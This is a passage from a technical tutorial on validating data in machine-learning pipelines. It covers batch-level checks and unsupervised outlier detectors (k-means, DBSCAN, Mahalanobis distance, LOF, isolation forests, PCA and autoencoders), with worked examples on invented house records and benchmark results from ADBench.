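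The order requires Equifax to review system changes that could materially affect consumer reports and to monitor the results afterwards. For a code change, the most sensitive check is often to run the same records through the old and new versions. Suppose a fault lowers the scores of 1% of consumers by 25 points, which lowers the average by 0.25 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 and the company scores 10,000 different people each day, chance typically moves the average by about 1.4 points from one day to the next, which hides the fall. But if both versions score the same 10,000 people, about 100 scores will differ, whereas a pure refactoring should change none.

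This check would also catch Google's −1 bug, provided the test included the lookup that fails. If the test used stored feature values instead of live lookups, both versions would produce the same predictions and the bug would reach production. When the problem comes from outside the code, such as a supplier switching units, there are no two versions to compare, so the company has to compare new data with old.

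### Comparing whole batches with earlier ones

One approach is to write tests for each batch. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, by Schelter, Lange and colleagues, describes a system from Amazon that lets engineers declare checks for their data. A related paper, *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines*, presents Deequ, an open-source library for such checks, which can suggest constraints from a profile of a dataset and derive thresholds from earlier quality measurements. For the house data, an engineer might require that no area is missing and that the average area stays between 95 and 105 m².

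Each threshold still concerns a property that somebody, or the library, selected in advance. Redyuk, Markl and Schelter (2020), in *Towards Unsupervised Data Quality Validation on Dynamic Data*, object that knowledge of the data is often incomplete and that the data change over time. Manually labelled examples of bad data are the usual alternative, but they take expert work to produce. Redyuk and colleagues therefore proposed an unsupervised method. Together with Zoi Kaoudi, they developed the idea further in *Automating Data Quality Validation for Dynamic Data Ingestion* (2021), which uses nearest neighbours on batch statistics. The basic procedure is:

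1. Summarise each past batch with a list of numbers, such as the mean, the maximum and the share of missing values in each column.
2. Put these statistics on a common scale, so that one measured in square metres doesn't outweigh one measured in rooms.
3. Find the past batches whose statistics are closest to those of the new batch, and average the distances to them.
4. Raise an alert if the average is larger than is normal among the past batches.

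Suppose a company receives 500 house records a day and summarises each day by the average area and the average number of rooms. These are invented figures for five past days and two new ones:

| Batch | Average area (m²) | Average rooms | Average distance to the three nearest past batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | 98.7 to 101.1 | 3.95 to 4.04 | At most 1.7 |
| New batch with one error like record A | 102.0 | 4.00 | 1.1 |
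| New batch with 50 areas in square feet | 197.6 | 4.00 | 74 |

The distances are in units of each statistic's normal daily variation, which is about 1.3 m² for the average area and 0.045 for the average number of rooms. The batch from the agency that sends 50 areas in square feet clearly stands out. But the single mistyped record raises the average area by only 2 m², so its batch looks ordinary. Adding the largest area to the statistics would reveal that record, but a mansion would trigger the same alert. Detectors that score each record separately are better suited to finding one wrong record among hundreds of good ones.

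Comparing a new batch with its nearest neighbours works better than comparing it with a single long-run average when batches follow a pattern. If weekend records always differ from weekday ones, a new Saturday will be close to earlier Saturdays, even though it is far from the average of all days. The weakness is that if a batch full of −1 values gets through once, it becomes a past batch, and the next batch with the same fault will have a near neighbour.

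The combined distance between batches can also hide a large fault in one column when a table has many columns. With 50 columns and seven statistics for each, every batch becomes a list of 350 numbers. If these vary independently, two ordinary batches are typically √(2 × 350) ≈ 26 units apart. A fault that moves one statistic by 10 times its normal variation increases the distance only to √(700 + 100) ≈ 28. A simple rule for that statistic would easily catch the fault, so the combined distance works best alongside checks on individual columns.

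A fault in a small slice of the data may barely change a batch's statistics, for the same reason that it barely changes overall accuracy. *Data Ingestion Validation Through Stable Conditional Metrics with Ranking and Filtering* (2024) addresses this by computing statistics on parts of the data that meet some condition, such as the requests from one country. To limit alerts, it focuses on statistics that have been stable in the past. In the −1 example, the share of −1 within the affected slice jumps from 1% to 100%, however small the slice is.

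### When to stop the pipeline

More checks also mean more false alarms, which do more harm than wasting the time spent reading them. When alerts automatically block retraining, a false alarm leaves an outdated model in use, but blocking too rarely means training new models on corrupted data. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where engineering bugs meant that almost every batch contained some corrupted features. An alert for any corruption would have fired nearly every day, so alerts needed to identify the batches that were bad enough to justify blocking.

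Their approach also summarises each batch and compares the summaries. None of the existing methods they adapted was accurate enough on its own, so they developed GATE. In a case study on Instagram data, GATE's precision (the share of alerts that point to a real problem) was on average 2.1 times the baseline's.

Suppose a pipeline has ten bad batches a year and the old method catches eight of them, along with 32 false alarms, for a precision of 20%. A method with 2.1 times that precision, or 42%, would catch the same eight with only about 11 false alarms. We can't calculate the actual precision from the ratio alone, but since precision can't exceed 100%, an average improvement of 2.1 times implies that more than half of the baseline's alerts were false in at least some of the comparisons.

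*Auto-Validate by-History* describes a method that uses statistics from a pipeline's earlier runs to choose constraints automatically. It looks for the set that should catch the most kinds of data error while keeping the expected false-alarm rate below a limit the engineer sets. The paper's tests used 2,000 production pipelines at Microsoft. The false-alarm estimate comes from past runs, so it is reliable only while the pipeline's ordinary behaviour stays roughly the same. A holiday season or a new group of customers can set off alerts even when the data contains no errors.

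Even accurate alerts are useful only if someone acts on them. *On the experiences of adopting automated data validation in an industrial machine learning project* (Lwakatare, Rånge and colleagues, 2021), a study of a project with the telecoms company Ericsson, found that building and maintaining the validation tools takes considerable engineering work. The person who receives an alert may also be unable to fix its cause. In the −1 outage, the faulty code belongs to the serving system, so the team that trains the model may have to persuade another team to change it. Until the code is fixed, the training team can exclude the affected slice from the training data or keep using the last model trained before the bug.

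## How clustering and other unsupervised detectors score three house records

Checks on whole batches usually miss a single error like record A, whereas an outlier detector scores each record separately. Seldon's *Outliner Detection*, a guide to software for running models in production, describes a design in which the detector works on a logged copy of each request while the model answers the original. In this design, the model's price for record A may reach the customer before the alert reaches an engineer.

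The calculations below use the earlier house data. The training homes have a mean area of 100 m² (standard deviation 30) and a mean of four rooms (standard deviation 1), and the correlation between area and room count is 0.8. Record A is the mistyped flat (1,076 m², four rooms), record B is the odd combination (60 m², seven rooms), and record C is the real mansion (400 m², 12 rooms).

### Putting the features on one scale

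Many detectors measure distances, which depend on the units. In raw units, record B is √(40² + 3²) ≈ 40 away from the average home. An ordinary five-room home of 145 m² is √(45² + 1²) ≈ 45 away, so it would seem more unusual than B. This happens because three extra rooms count for no more than three extra square metres. If the table gave areas in hectares, area would count for too little instead. Record A would be only 0.1 away from the average home, and its enormous area would go unnoticed.

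Standardising each feature with its training mean and standard deviation removes the units:

| Record | Standardised area | Standardised rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1,076 − 100) / 30 = 32.5 | (4 − 4) / 1 = 0 |
| B | (60 − 100) / 30 = −1.33 | (7 − 4) / 1 = 3 |
| C | (400 − 100) / 30 = 10 | (12 − 4) / 1 = 8 |

The mean and standard deviation must come from the training data. If the software standardised each new batch with that batch's own mean and standard deviation, an agency that sent every area in square feet would get the same standardised values as one that sent square metres, and the detectors would miss the error.

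### Clustering with k-means

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, works as follows:

1. Choose a number of clusters, k, and place k centres among the training records.
2. Assign each training record to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the records assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

A new record's outlier score is its distance to the nearest centre:

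score(x) = minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖.

With k = 1, the only centre is the mean, which standardising has moved to (0, 0). Record A scores √(32.5² + 0²) = 32.5, record B √(1.33² + 3²) = 3.3 and record C √(10² + 8²) = 12.8.

One centre is too few for these data. A home of 190 m² with seven rooms is large but unremarkable, since the line from the training data predicts 6.4 rooms for that area. Its standardised values are (3, 3), so it scores 4.2, which is higher than record B. Suppose k = 4 instead, and the centres settle along the diagonal at (−1.5, −1.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The order of the two homes is now correct:

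| Record | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| B | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| C | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary large home (190 m², 7 rooms) | 4.2 | 2.1 |

More centres are not always better. If k equals the number of training records, every record becomes its own centre, including any mistyped home, and the next home with the same mistake scores close to zero. This can also happen with a small k. K-means minimises the total squared distance, and one record 32 standard deviations from the rest may add so much to that total that it gets its own centre.

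K-means can miss outliers because it measures distance equally in all directions around a centre. In the house data, a given distance from the centre may be normal along the diagonal but rare across it. Adding centres along the diagonal partly corrects this, but only if the engineer chooses k well. The usual methods for choosing k are designed to describe clusters rather than find outliers.

### DBSCAN and its noise label

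DBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that can leave some records unclustered. It needs a radius ε and a minimum number of records, MinPts. A record is a core point if at least MinPts records, counting itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of one another belong to the same cluster, and any other record joins a cluster if it lies within ε of one of that cluster's core points. DBSCAN labels the remaining records as noise.

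The algorithm labels the records it clusters but has no built-in rule for records that arrive later. Clustering everything again with the new record is slow and can hide repeated errors. If MinPts is 5 and record A arrives five times, the five copies form their own cluster instead of being labeled noise. It is usually better to keep the original clusters and label a new record noise if no core point lies within ε of it.

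Suppose ε is 0.5 and MinPts is 5. Record A is noise because its area alone puts it at least (1,076 − 220) / 30 ≈ 28.5 away from every training home. Record C is also noise because it is at least 6 away on area and 4 away on rooms, which makes its distance at least √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2. If the core point nearest to record B is a 75 m² home with five rooms, B is √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 away and is noise too, but it would join the cluster if ε were 2.5.

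Using DBSCAN's noise label to detect outliers has two weaknesses, both raised in *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000). Which records count as noise depends heavily on the algorithm's parameters, and the label is binary, so it doesn't show how far out a record lies. Records A, B and C all get the same label. Scoring each record by its distance to the nearest core point fixes the second problem, but ε and MinPts still determine which records are core points.

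### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes the direction into account. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which contains each feature's variance and each pair's covariance. For a record x and a training mean μ, the squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two standardised features z₁ and z₂ with correlation r, this becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

For record B, the numerator of d² is 1.78 + 6.4 + 9 = 17.18, and dividing by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 gives 47.7. The middle term is positive because B has a below-average area but an above-average number of rooms, although the two features are positively correlated. For the mansion, the middle term is −128, which reduces the numerator from 164 to 36 and gives a d² of 100.

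If the training data follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2) when there are two features. One ordinary home in 1,000 therefore exceeds −2 ln(0.001) = 13.8, which can serve as a cutoff. All three records are above it. Without the correlation, d² for record B would be only 1.78 + 9 = 10.8, and B would pass. (Room counts are whole numbers and house sizes are usually skewed, so the true false alarm rate at 13.8 may not be 0.1%.)

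Another way to write the formula shows why each record is far out:

d² = z₁² + (z₂ − r z₁)² / (1 − r²).

The first term measures how unusual the area is. The second measures how unusual the room count is for a home of that area.

| Record | Area | Rooms, given the area | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,058 | 1,882 | 2,940 |
| B | 1.8 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The mansion's second term is zero because it has exactly the 12 rooms that the line predicts. From the totals alone, an engineer could tell only that B and C are both unusual. The split shows that B has a strange number of rooms for its size, while C is just very large. The mistyped flat is extreme both in size and in its number of rooms for that size.

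The method describes the training data with one centre and one ellipse. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022) notes that ellipses limit how well it can summarise data of other shapes. If half the training homes are small flats and half are large farmhouses, the mean lies between the two groups. There may be no homes there, but a record at that point would get a d² near zero. The number of values to estimate also grows quickly, because m features need m means and m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances. That is five values for two features and 1,325 for 50.

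### Nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor

A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no particular shape for the groups of records. It scores a record by its distance to the kth nearest training record, or by its average distance to the k nearest. A record between the flats and the farmhouses would be far from both groups, so it would get a high score.

A single distance threshold can fail when groups differ in density. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100 and two outliers, one of which lies just outside the dense cluster. That outlier is closer to the dense cluster than points in the loose cluster typically are to each other, so any threshold low enough to flag it also flags the loose cluster. In housing data, identical flats in a new tower could form the dense cluster and scattered rural houses the loose one.

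Their local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. For a record p, the steps are:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of p. The distance to the kth one is p's k-distance.
2. For each neighbour o, compute the reachability distance, which is the larger of o's k-distance and the actual distance between p and o. This stops very small distances from making the result erratic.
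3. Take the average reachability distance to the neighbours. Its inverse is p's local density.
4. Divide the neighbours' average local density by p's own. The result is the LOF.

A LOF near 1 means that p lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a high LOF means that p is much more isolated than its neighbours.

In a small example, five training homes have standardised areas of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With k = 2 and rooms ignored for now, the k-distance is 0.5 for the three middle homes and 1 for the two at the ends. The home at 0 has neighbours at −0.5 and 0.5, and both reachability distances are 0.5, so its density is 1/0.5 = 2. The home at 0.5 has neighbours at 0 and 1. Its reachability distance is 0.5 to the home at 0 and 1 to the home at 1, because the latter's k-distance is 1. The average is 0.75, so the density is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The homes at −1, −0.5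 and 1 have the same density.

The LOF of the home at 0 is therefore 1.33 / 2 = 0.67, and the other four homes each have an LOF of 1.25. Record A is at 32.5, and its nearest homes are at 1 and 0.5. The reachability distances are 31.5 and 32, which average 31.75, so A's density is 0.0315. Its LOF is 1.33 / 0.0315 ≈ 42.

On area alone, record B scores 1.2 and looks ordinary. To include rooms, the example uses five training homes of 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160 m² with two, three, four, five and six rooms respectively. The same steps in two dimensions give scores of 14.6 for record A, 1.9 for B and 5.0 for C, while the training homes again score between 0.67 and 1.25.

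Breunig and colleagues prove that a record deep inside a cluster has a LOF close to 1 if the reachability distances there are similar. If the largest distance is (1 + ε) times the smallest, the LOF lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. (This ε is not DBSCAN's radius.) The bound is weak in a loose cluster. If the distances vary by a factor of two, as in the example, it only limits the LOF to between 0.5 and 2. Record B's LOF of 1.9 would fall within that range if the bound applied to B.

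If more than k homes in a tower have exactly the same area and room count, their average reachability distance can be zero and their density infinite. A nearly identical flat would then get an enormous LOF. Breunig and colleagues' main definition assumes there are no duplicates, and they suggest handling duplicates by counting only neighbours with different coordinates. Tables of homes contain many duplicates because room counts are whole numbers and people round areas, so an engineer would need this correction or another.

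### Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures neither distance nor density. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012), in *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, start from the observation that outliers are few and different, which makes them easy to separate from everything else with random cuts. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training records.
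2. Pick a feature at random and cut the subsample at a random value between that feature's smallest and largest values.
3. Cut each part again in the same way, using the values that remain in it, until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Repeat with new subsamples to build a forest of such trees.
5. Send the record to be scored down every tree and average the number of cuts it meets, called the path length.

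By default, Weka's *IsolationForest* draws 256 records per tree and builds 100 trees. For an average path length E[h] and a subsample of n records, the score is

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, roughly ln(i) + 0.577. c(n) is the average path length in a comparable random tree, and dividing by it makes scores comparable between forests built from different subsample sizes. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12 and c(256) is 12.24 − 1.99 ≈ 10.25. A record with an average path of 10.25 scores 0.5, and one with an average path of 2 scores 2^(−2/10.25) ≈ 0.87. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026) uses the same formula to monitor a cyclotron.

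If record A is in the subsample, the areas run from 40 to 1,076 m². A random cut on area has an 83% chance of falling between 220 and 1,076 m², which isolates A. Half of the cuts are on the number of rooms, and these can't isolate A because it has an average number of them. The first cut therefore isolates A with a probability of about 41%, and on average it takes between two and three cuts. The units don't matter, because converting square metres to square feet scales the range and every possible cut by the same factor.

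Suppose the forest learns only from clean data, with no area above 220 m², and then scores record A as a new record. Every cut on area is below 220 m², so record A and a 221 m² home with four rooms follow the same path in every tree and get exactly the same score. That score may still be fairly high, since homes at the edge of the data tend to have short paths, but it can't reflect the 855 m² difference between the two homes.

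Ulrich, Krňávek and colleagues (2025), in *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario*, give an example in which this goes badly wrong. They build a tree from 12 points in two groups, one near (25, 90) and the other near (95, 20). The new point (25, 20) is far from both, but the tree's first cut sends it to the second group. The later cuts there were all chosen for points with a first coordinate of at least 90, and the new point lands in the same leaf as the training point (90, 20), at a depth of 5. The training point (105, 20), at the edge of its own group, has a depth of only 2, so the new point looks more normal than that training point. This is compatible with a theorem in Pelletier's (2024) *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, because the theorem establishes that forests are effective at finding isolated points within a finite sample.

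Ulrich and colleagues propose trees that halve a declared range instead of cutting the range of the data. The schema for the house data allows areas from 10 to 10,000 m², so the first five area cuts are at about 5,005, 2,508, 1,259, 634 and 322 m². The fourth cut separates record A from all training homes and the fifth separates the mansion, while a 221 m² home stays with the largest training homes. The schema's wide range is useful here, but too wide a range would put many cuts in empty space.

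A nearest-neighbour variant draws a sphere around each sampled training record. According to *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024), any point outside all the spheres gets the highest possible score. This method flags both A and C but can't rank them, because they get the same score.

Standard forests can also miss outliers because they cut one feature at a time. Hariri and colleagues fitted a forest to a round cloud of points and scored the space around it. The scores should have risen equally in all directions, but they were lower in bands running out from the cloud parallel to the axes. With clusters at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands crossed near (0, 0) and (10, 10) and formed "ghost" clusters, where a new point would look normal although no training point was near. *Anomaly detection using data depth* reports a similar effect in a two-feature test, where a forest of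 500 trees missed every outlier because all of them had ordinary values in one feature. According to the paper, the problem should shrink as the number of features grows.

In the house data, how quickly a tree isolates record B depends on the order of the cuts. If the tree first separates homes with more than six rooms, B joins a few large houses and soon reaches a leaf. If it first separates homes under 70 m², B joins many small flats, and every later cut on rooms keeps it with the flats that have the most rooms. Hariri and colleagues' extended forest uses sloping cuts that each combine several features. A cut parallel to the diagonal of the house data could separate B at once.

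### Principal components and autoencoders

Another family of detectors compresses each record, tries to restore it and uses the error as the score. If x̂ is the restored version of a record x with m features, the reconstruction error is

error = (1/m) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses records by keeping only the directions in which the training data vary most. For the two standardised house features, the main direction is the diagonal, along which area and rooms rise together. The data's variance is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 along the diagonal and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 across it. If PCA keeps only the diagonal, it replaces both standardised values with their average, so record B's −1.33 and 3 both become 0.83.

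| Record | Restored version | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 588 m², 20.3 rooms | 264.6 |
| B | 125 m², 4.8 rooms | 4.7 |
| C | 370 m², 13 rooms | 1.0 |

The average PCA reconstruction error on the training data is 0.1. Record B's error is 47 times the average, so PCA easily detects the odd combination. The mansion's error is ten times the average. If the data are normally distributed, one ordinary home in 1,000 has an error above 10.8 times the average. The mansion would therefore narrowly pass a PCA check set at that 1-in-1,000 level, although the Mahalanobis distance clearly flags it at the same level.

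A slightly different mansion would have no error at all. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, restate an older proof of this. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions that PCA keeps. PCA restores a record x (written as a row) as xVVᵀ. For any record of the form a = cVᵀ,

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The restored record equals the original, so the error is zero, and nothing limits the size of c. In the house data, a home of 1,300 m² with 44 rooms lies 40 standard deviations above the mean on both features. It passes the schema, and PCA restores it perfectly.

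Probabilistic PCA closes this gap by fitting a probability model to the data. The model assumes that positions along the kept components are normally distributed and that all other directions contain a smaller, equal amount of noise. A record's score is the negative logarithm of its probability density under the model. With two features and one component, the model reproduces the full covariance matrix, so the score is d²/2 + 1.3, where d is the Mahalanobis distance. Records A, B and C score 1,471, 25.2 and 51.3, and an average home scores 1.3. In tables with many features, probabilistic PCA needs far fewer parameters than the full covariance matrix, but it ignores differences in variance among the remaining directions.

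An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder compresses the record into a narrow middle layer and a decoder expands it again. The narrow layer matters because a network that copied every input unchanged couldn't detect anything, as *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) points out. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can follow curved patterns, for instance if large houses have bigger rooms rather than more of them.

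Bouman and Heskes show that autoencoders can fail in the same way as PCA. The proof for linear networks is almost identical to the one for PCA. They also trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data with two features and found regions far outside the data where the reconstruction error was almost zero, in one case lower than for many ordinary points. They attribute this to the networks becoming linear beyond the edge of the data, as the house-price network did, which can let an autoencoder reconstruct points along some direction almost perfectly.

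Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which makes distant points hard to reconstruct. With these units, the reconstruction error rose as it should outside a single cluster, but it was much too low in a strip between two clusters. In tests on images of digits, the failures depended on the network's random starting values, and regions of low error sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Good results on a few known outliers are therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch others.

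Bouman and Heskes advise users to look for such regions before relying on an autoencoder. With two features, an engineer can easily score a grid of areas and room counts across the full range the schema allows and look for low errors outside the training range. With many features, the search becomes an optimisation problem that starts from points in the autoencoder's middle layer.

### Categories and irrelevant features

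Real housing tables also contain categories, such as the type of heating. Analysts commonly give each category its own column of 0s and 1s. If 1% of homes have a heat pump, that column has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a home with a heat pump gets a value of 9.9 in it after standardising. A distance-based detector would therefore treat the heat pump as almost as unusual as the mansion's area.

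Gower's distance avoids this by calculating a difference for each feature and averaging the results. For numbers, the difference is a share of the training range. For categories, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. But categories can still dominate the distance. With area, rooms and heating as features, record B differs from an average flat with the same heating by (40/180 + 3/7 + 0) / 3 = 0.22, while two average flats that differ only in heating are 1/3 = 0.33 apart. The data alone don't determine how much a difference in heating should count, so someone has to decide.

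Isolation forests can separate one category from all the others in a single cut, which quickly isolates any home in a rare category. *Isolation forests* (2021) proposes scores that compare the share of records in a branch with the share of the feature space the branch occupies. These scores improved results on many public datasets and helped particularly with cuts that separate a single category, though they sometimes needed more trees. An autoencoder can predict a probability for each category and calculate its error using the probability it gave the true category.

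Irrelevant features are a problem for all these methods. Suppose the house table has 98 more columns, all independent of the first two and of each other, such as the last digits of various reference numbers. On average, each adds 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, d². An ordinary home now has a d² of about 100, and the 99.9% cutoff rises from 13.8 to 149. Record B gets 47.7 from area and rooms and about 98 from the other columns, a total of about 146, so it falls below the cutoff more often than not. The mansion, at about 198, is nearly always above it.

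The forest is worse at detecting record A in this case than the Mahalanobis distance is. It picks one of 100 features at random for each cut, so in about 90% of trees a path of ten cuts contains no cut on area. In those trees, the flat's area of 1,076 m² does not help to isolate it.

### Outliers in the detector's own training data

The calculations so far assume clean training data, but the detector may have learned from records that contain the same errors it should find. Suppose a share p of the training records are copies of record A. They pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the variance. If D is A's squared Mahalanobis distance under the clean data, the contaminated data give

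d² = (1 − p) D / (1 + pD).

| Share of training records like A | d² for record A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,940 |
| 0.1% | 745 |
| 1% | 96 |
| 10% | 9.0 |

As D grows, d² approaches (1 − p)/p. Once about 7% of the training records contain the same mistake, that limit is below 13.8, and a new copy of record A passes the check however large the error is.

A common remedy is the minimum covariance determinant method, which *Anomaly detection using data depth* describes. It estimates the mean and covariance from the most compact group of records, which is the subset of at least half the data whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. When copies make up 10% of the data and the estimate uses 75% of it, this group leaves out all the copies, so record A stands out again. Finding the exact group is slow, so software uses an approximation, and the task gets harder as features are added. *Applications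 of Signature Methods to Market Anomaly Detection* (2022) notes that the robust ellipse benefits from more data, whereas isolation forests work better with small samples.

Projection depth, another robust method, looks at the data from every direction u and finds the one in which the record is most extreme. For a set of training records X, its outlyingness is

O(x) = maxᵤ |xᵀu − med(Xᵀu)| / MAD(Xᵀu),

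where med is the median and MAD the median distance from it. The depth is 1/(1 + O), so outliers have a low depth. A minority of extreme records hardly moves a median. The direction also helps to explain the result. For record B it is roughly "rooms minus area", with similar weights on both, which tells an engineer that the home has too many rooms for its size.

The depth paper compared projection depth with an autoencoder, using 700 training records with 10 or 20 features. Between 5% and 45% of the records were outliers, all far outside the ordinary data. Projection depth separated the outliers in the test data perfectly. The autoencoder failed in most runs once outliers exceeded 10% of its training data, because it had learned to restore them too. Training it with a loss less sensitive to outliers made little difference. These outliers favoured a method based on extreme directions, and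 the paper acknowledges that a more elaborate autoencoder might do better.

Neighbour-based detectors have particular trouble with repeated errors. If k training homes contain nearly the same mistake as record A, they are its k nearest neighbours and are just as isolated from the rest, so A's LOF is about 1. A larger k helps if it exceeds the number of copies. In the depth paper's two-feature test, 10 of the 100 training records were outliers on one side of the data, and the test data had outliers on both sides. LOF with 25 neighbours found most of the test outliers but gave higher scores to those on the side with no training outliers. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of its training data, found only the outliers on that side.

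A few errors in the training data can help an isolation forest. If 10 of 10,000 training homes are mistyped like record A, about 23% of subsamples of 256 contain at least one. Trees built from those subsamples can cut above 220 m² and so separate 221 m² from 1,076 m². But too many errors would form a group that takes many cuts to break up. Liu and colleagues call this masking, and they use small subsamples partly to reduce it.

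### Errors and true extremes get similar scores

The following scores come from the invented examples above, with the 190 m² home for comparison:

| Score | A (typing error) | B (unknown) | C (real mansion) | Ordinary large home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = 4 | 31.1 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| Mahalanobis d² | 2,940 | 47.7 | 100 | 10 |
| LOF, five training homes | 14.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| PCA error | 264.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

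Three of the four scores rank record C, which is correct, above record B, which may well be an error. PCA ranks B higher, but only because it ignores size along the diagonal. It would therefore miss a house whose area and room count were both wrong by the same number of standard deviations. Breunig and colleagues quote the statistician Douglas Hawkins, who defined an outlier as an observation that deviates enough to arouse suspicion that a different mechanism produced it. Typing errors and the market for mansions are both different mechanisms, so the definition can cover correct records as well as errors.

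A high score also can't prove that record A is wrong. A warehouse converted into a home with 1,076 m² and four rooms would have an identical record, so every detector that uses only these two features must give both the same score. An engineer who knows that people sometimes enter square feet can divide the area by 10.76 and recalculate the score. Record A's squared Mahalanobis distance then falls from 2,940 to almost zero, while that of record C, the mansion, rises from 100 to about 264. This is good evidence of a unit error in A and against one in C, but the warehouse's distance would fall just as far as A's, so someone still has to check the floor plan.

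## Which detector finds which outlier, and where to set the threshold

The scores for the three house records show how each detector works, but not which one works best on real tables. Researchers compare detectors on datasets with labelled outliers, which they usually call anomalies.

### ADBench

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets, in 98,436 experiments. Fourteen algorithms are unsupervised, and the other 16 can learn from labelled anomalies. Most of the datasets are ordinary tables from fields such as healthcare, finance and web traffic, but ten come from images and texts that pretrained networks converted into tables. Half of the datasets contain at most 5% anomalies.

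Each algorithm used its default settings, trained on 70% of a dataset and scored the other 30%. Both parts contained the same share of anomalies, so the unsupervised detectors trained on data that included them.

No unsupervised detector was statistically better than the rest. The best on average was CBLOF, which scores a record by its distance to large clusters, but the best choice varied greatly between datasets. These are some of the AUROC values, in percent:

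| Dataset | Isolation forest | Nearest neighbours | LOF | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| http (web traffic) | 99.96 | 3.37 | 27.46 | 99.59 |
| pendigits (handwriting) | 94.76 | 72.95 | 47.99 | 93.75 |
| letter (images) | 61.07 | 86.19 | 84.49 | 46.18 |
| fraud (finance) | 90.38 | 93.56 | 94.92 | 90.62 |
| Wilt (botany) | 41.94 | 48.42 | 50.65 | 31.28 |

On http, the nearest-neighbour detector ranked the records almost exactly backwards, probably because the anomalies are heavily duplicated. The full dataset has 2,211 anomalies but only 72 distinct ones, so each distinct anomaly occurs about 31 times on average, compared with about 2.5 times for an ordinary record. A test anomaly therefore often has near-identical neighbours in the training data and gets a very low score.

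When Han and colleagues duplicated the anomalies up to six times, the AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by a median of 16%, while that of detectors trained with labels hardly changed. A program that repeatedly sends the same wrong value creates duplicates like these.

### Four types of anomaly

Real datasets mix several types of anomaly, so Han and colleagues also generated each type separately. They fitted a statistical model to a dataset's ordinary records, discarded the real anomalies, and altered the model to produce artificial ones. The third column below applies their methods to the house data, in raw units and with a single cluster.

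| Type | Recipe | In the house data | Best unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Multiply the covariance by 5 | Standard deviations of 67 m² and 2.2 rooms instead of 30 and 1 | LOF |
| Global | Draw each feature evenly between 1.1 times its minimum and 1.1 times its maximum | 44 to 242 m², 1.1 to 8.8 rooms | Nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | Keep each feature's own distribution but make the features independent | Small homes with many rooms, like record B | Nearest neighbours, then LOF |
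| Clustered | Multiply the mean by 5 | A group around 500 m² and 20 rooms | One-class SVM |

Local anomalies overlap heavily with ordinary records. In the house data, even the Mahalanobis distance, the ideal score for this recipe, would have an AUROC of only 83%, and about three quarters of these anomalies would fall below the cutoff of 13.8. A mediocre result on local anomalies may therefore be due as much to the test as to the detector.

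None of the global anomalies this recipe produces would have an area above 242 m², far below record A's 1,076 m². About 80% of them would have both values within the training range, and many would be odd combinations like record B. With more features, fewer anomalies would stay within every range.

LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, which fits its trouble with repeated errors.

On the original datasets, with 1% of the anomalies labelled, most of the algorithms designed to combine labelled and unlabelled records beat the best unsupervised detector. But on artificial local, global and dependency anomalies, the best unsupervised detector beat most of the algorithms that used labels. Knowing what kind of error to expect can therefore help more than having a few labelled examples.

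### Why later comparisons disagree

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compared 33 algorithms on 52 tables and found significant differences. The extended isolation forest, which uses sloping cuts, outperformed the most other algorithms. In the paper's 2023 preprint, which compared 32 algorithms, the distance to the kth nearest neighbour outperformed the most others, although the extended forest already had a slightly higher mean AUROC (77.3% against 76.9%). The order at the top is therefore not very stable.

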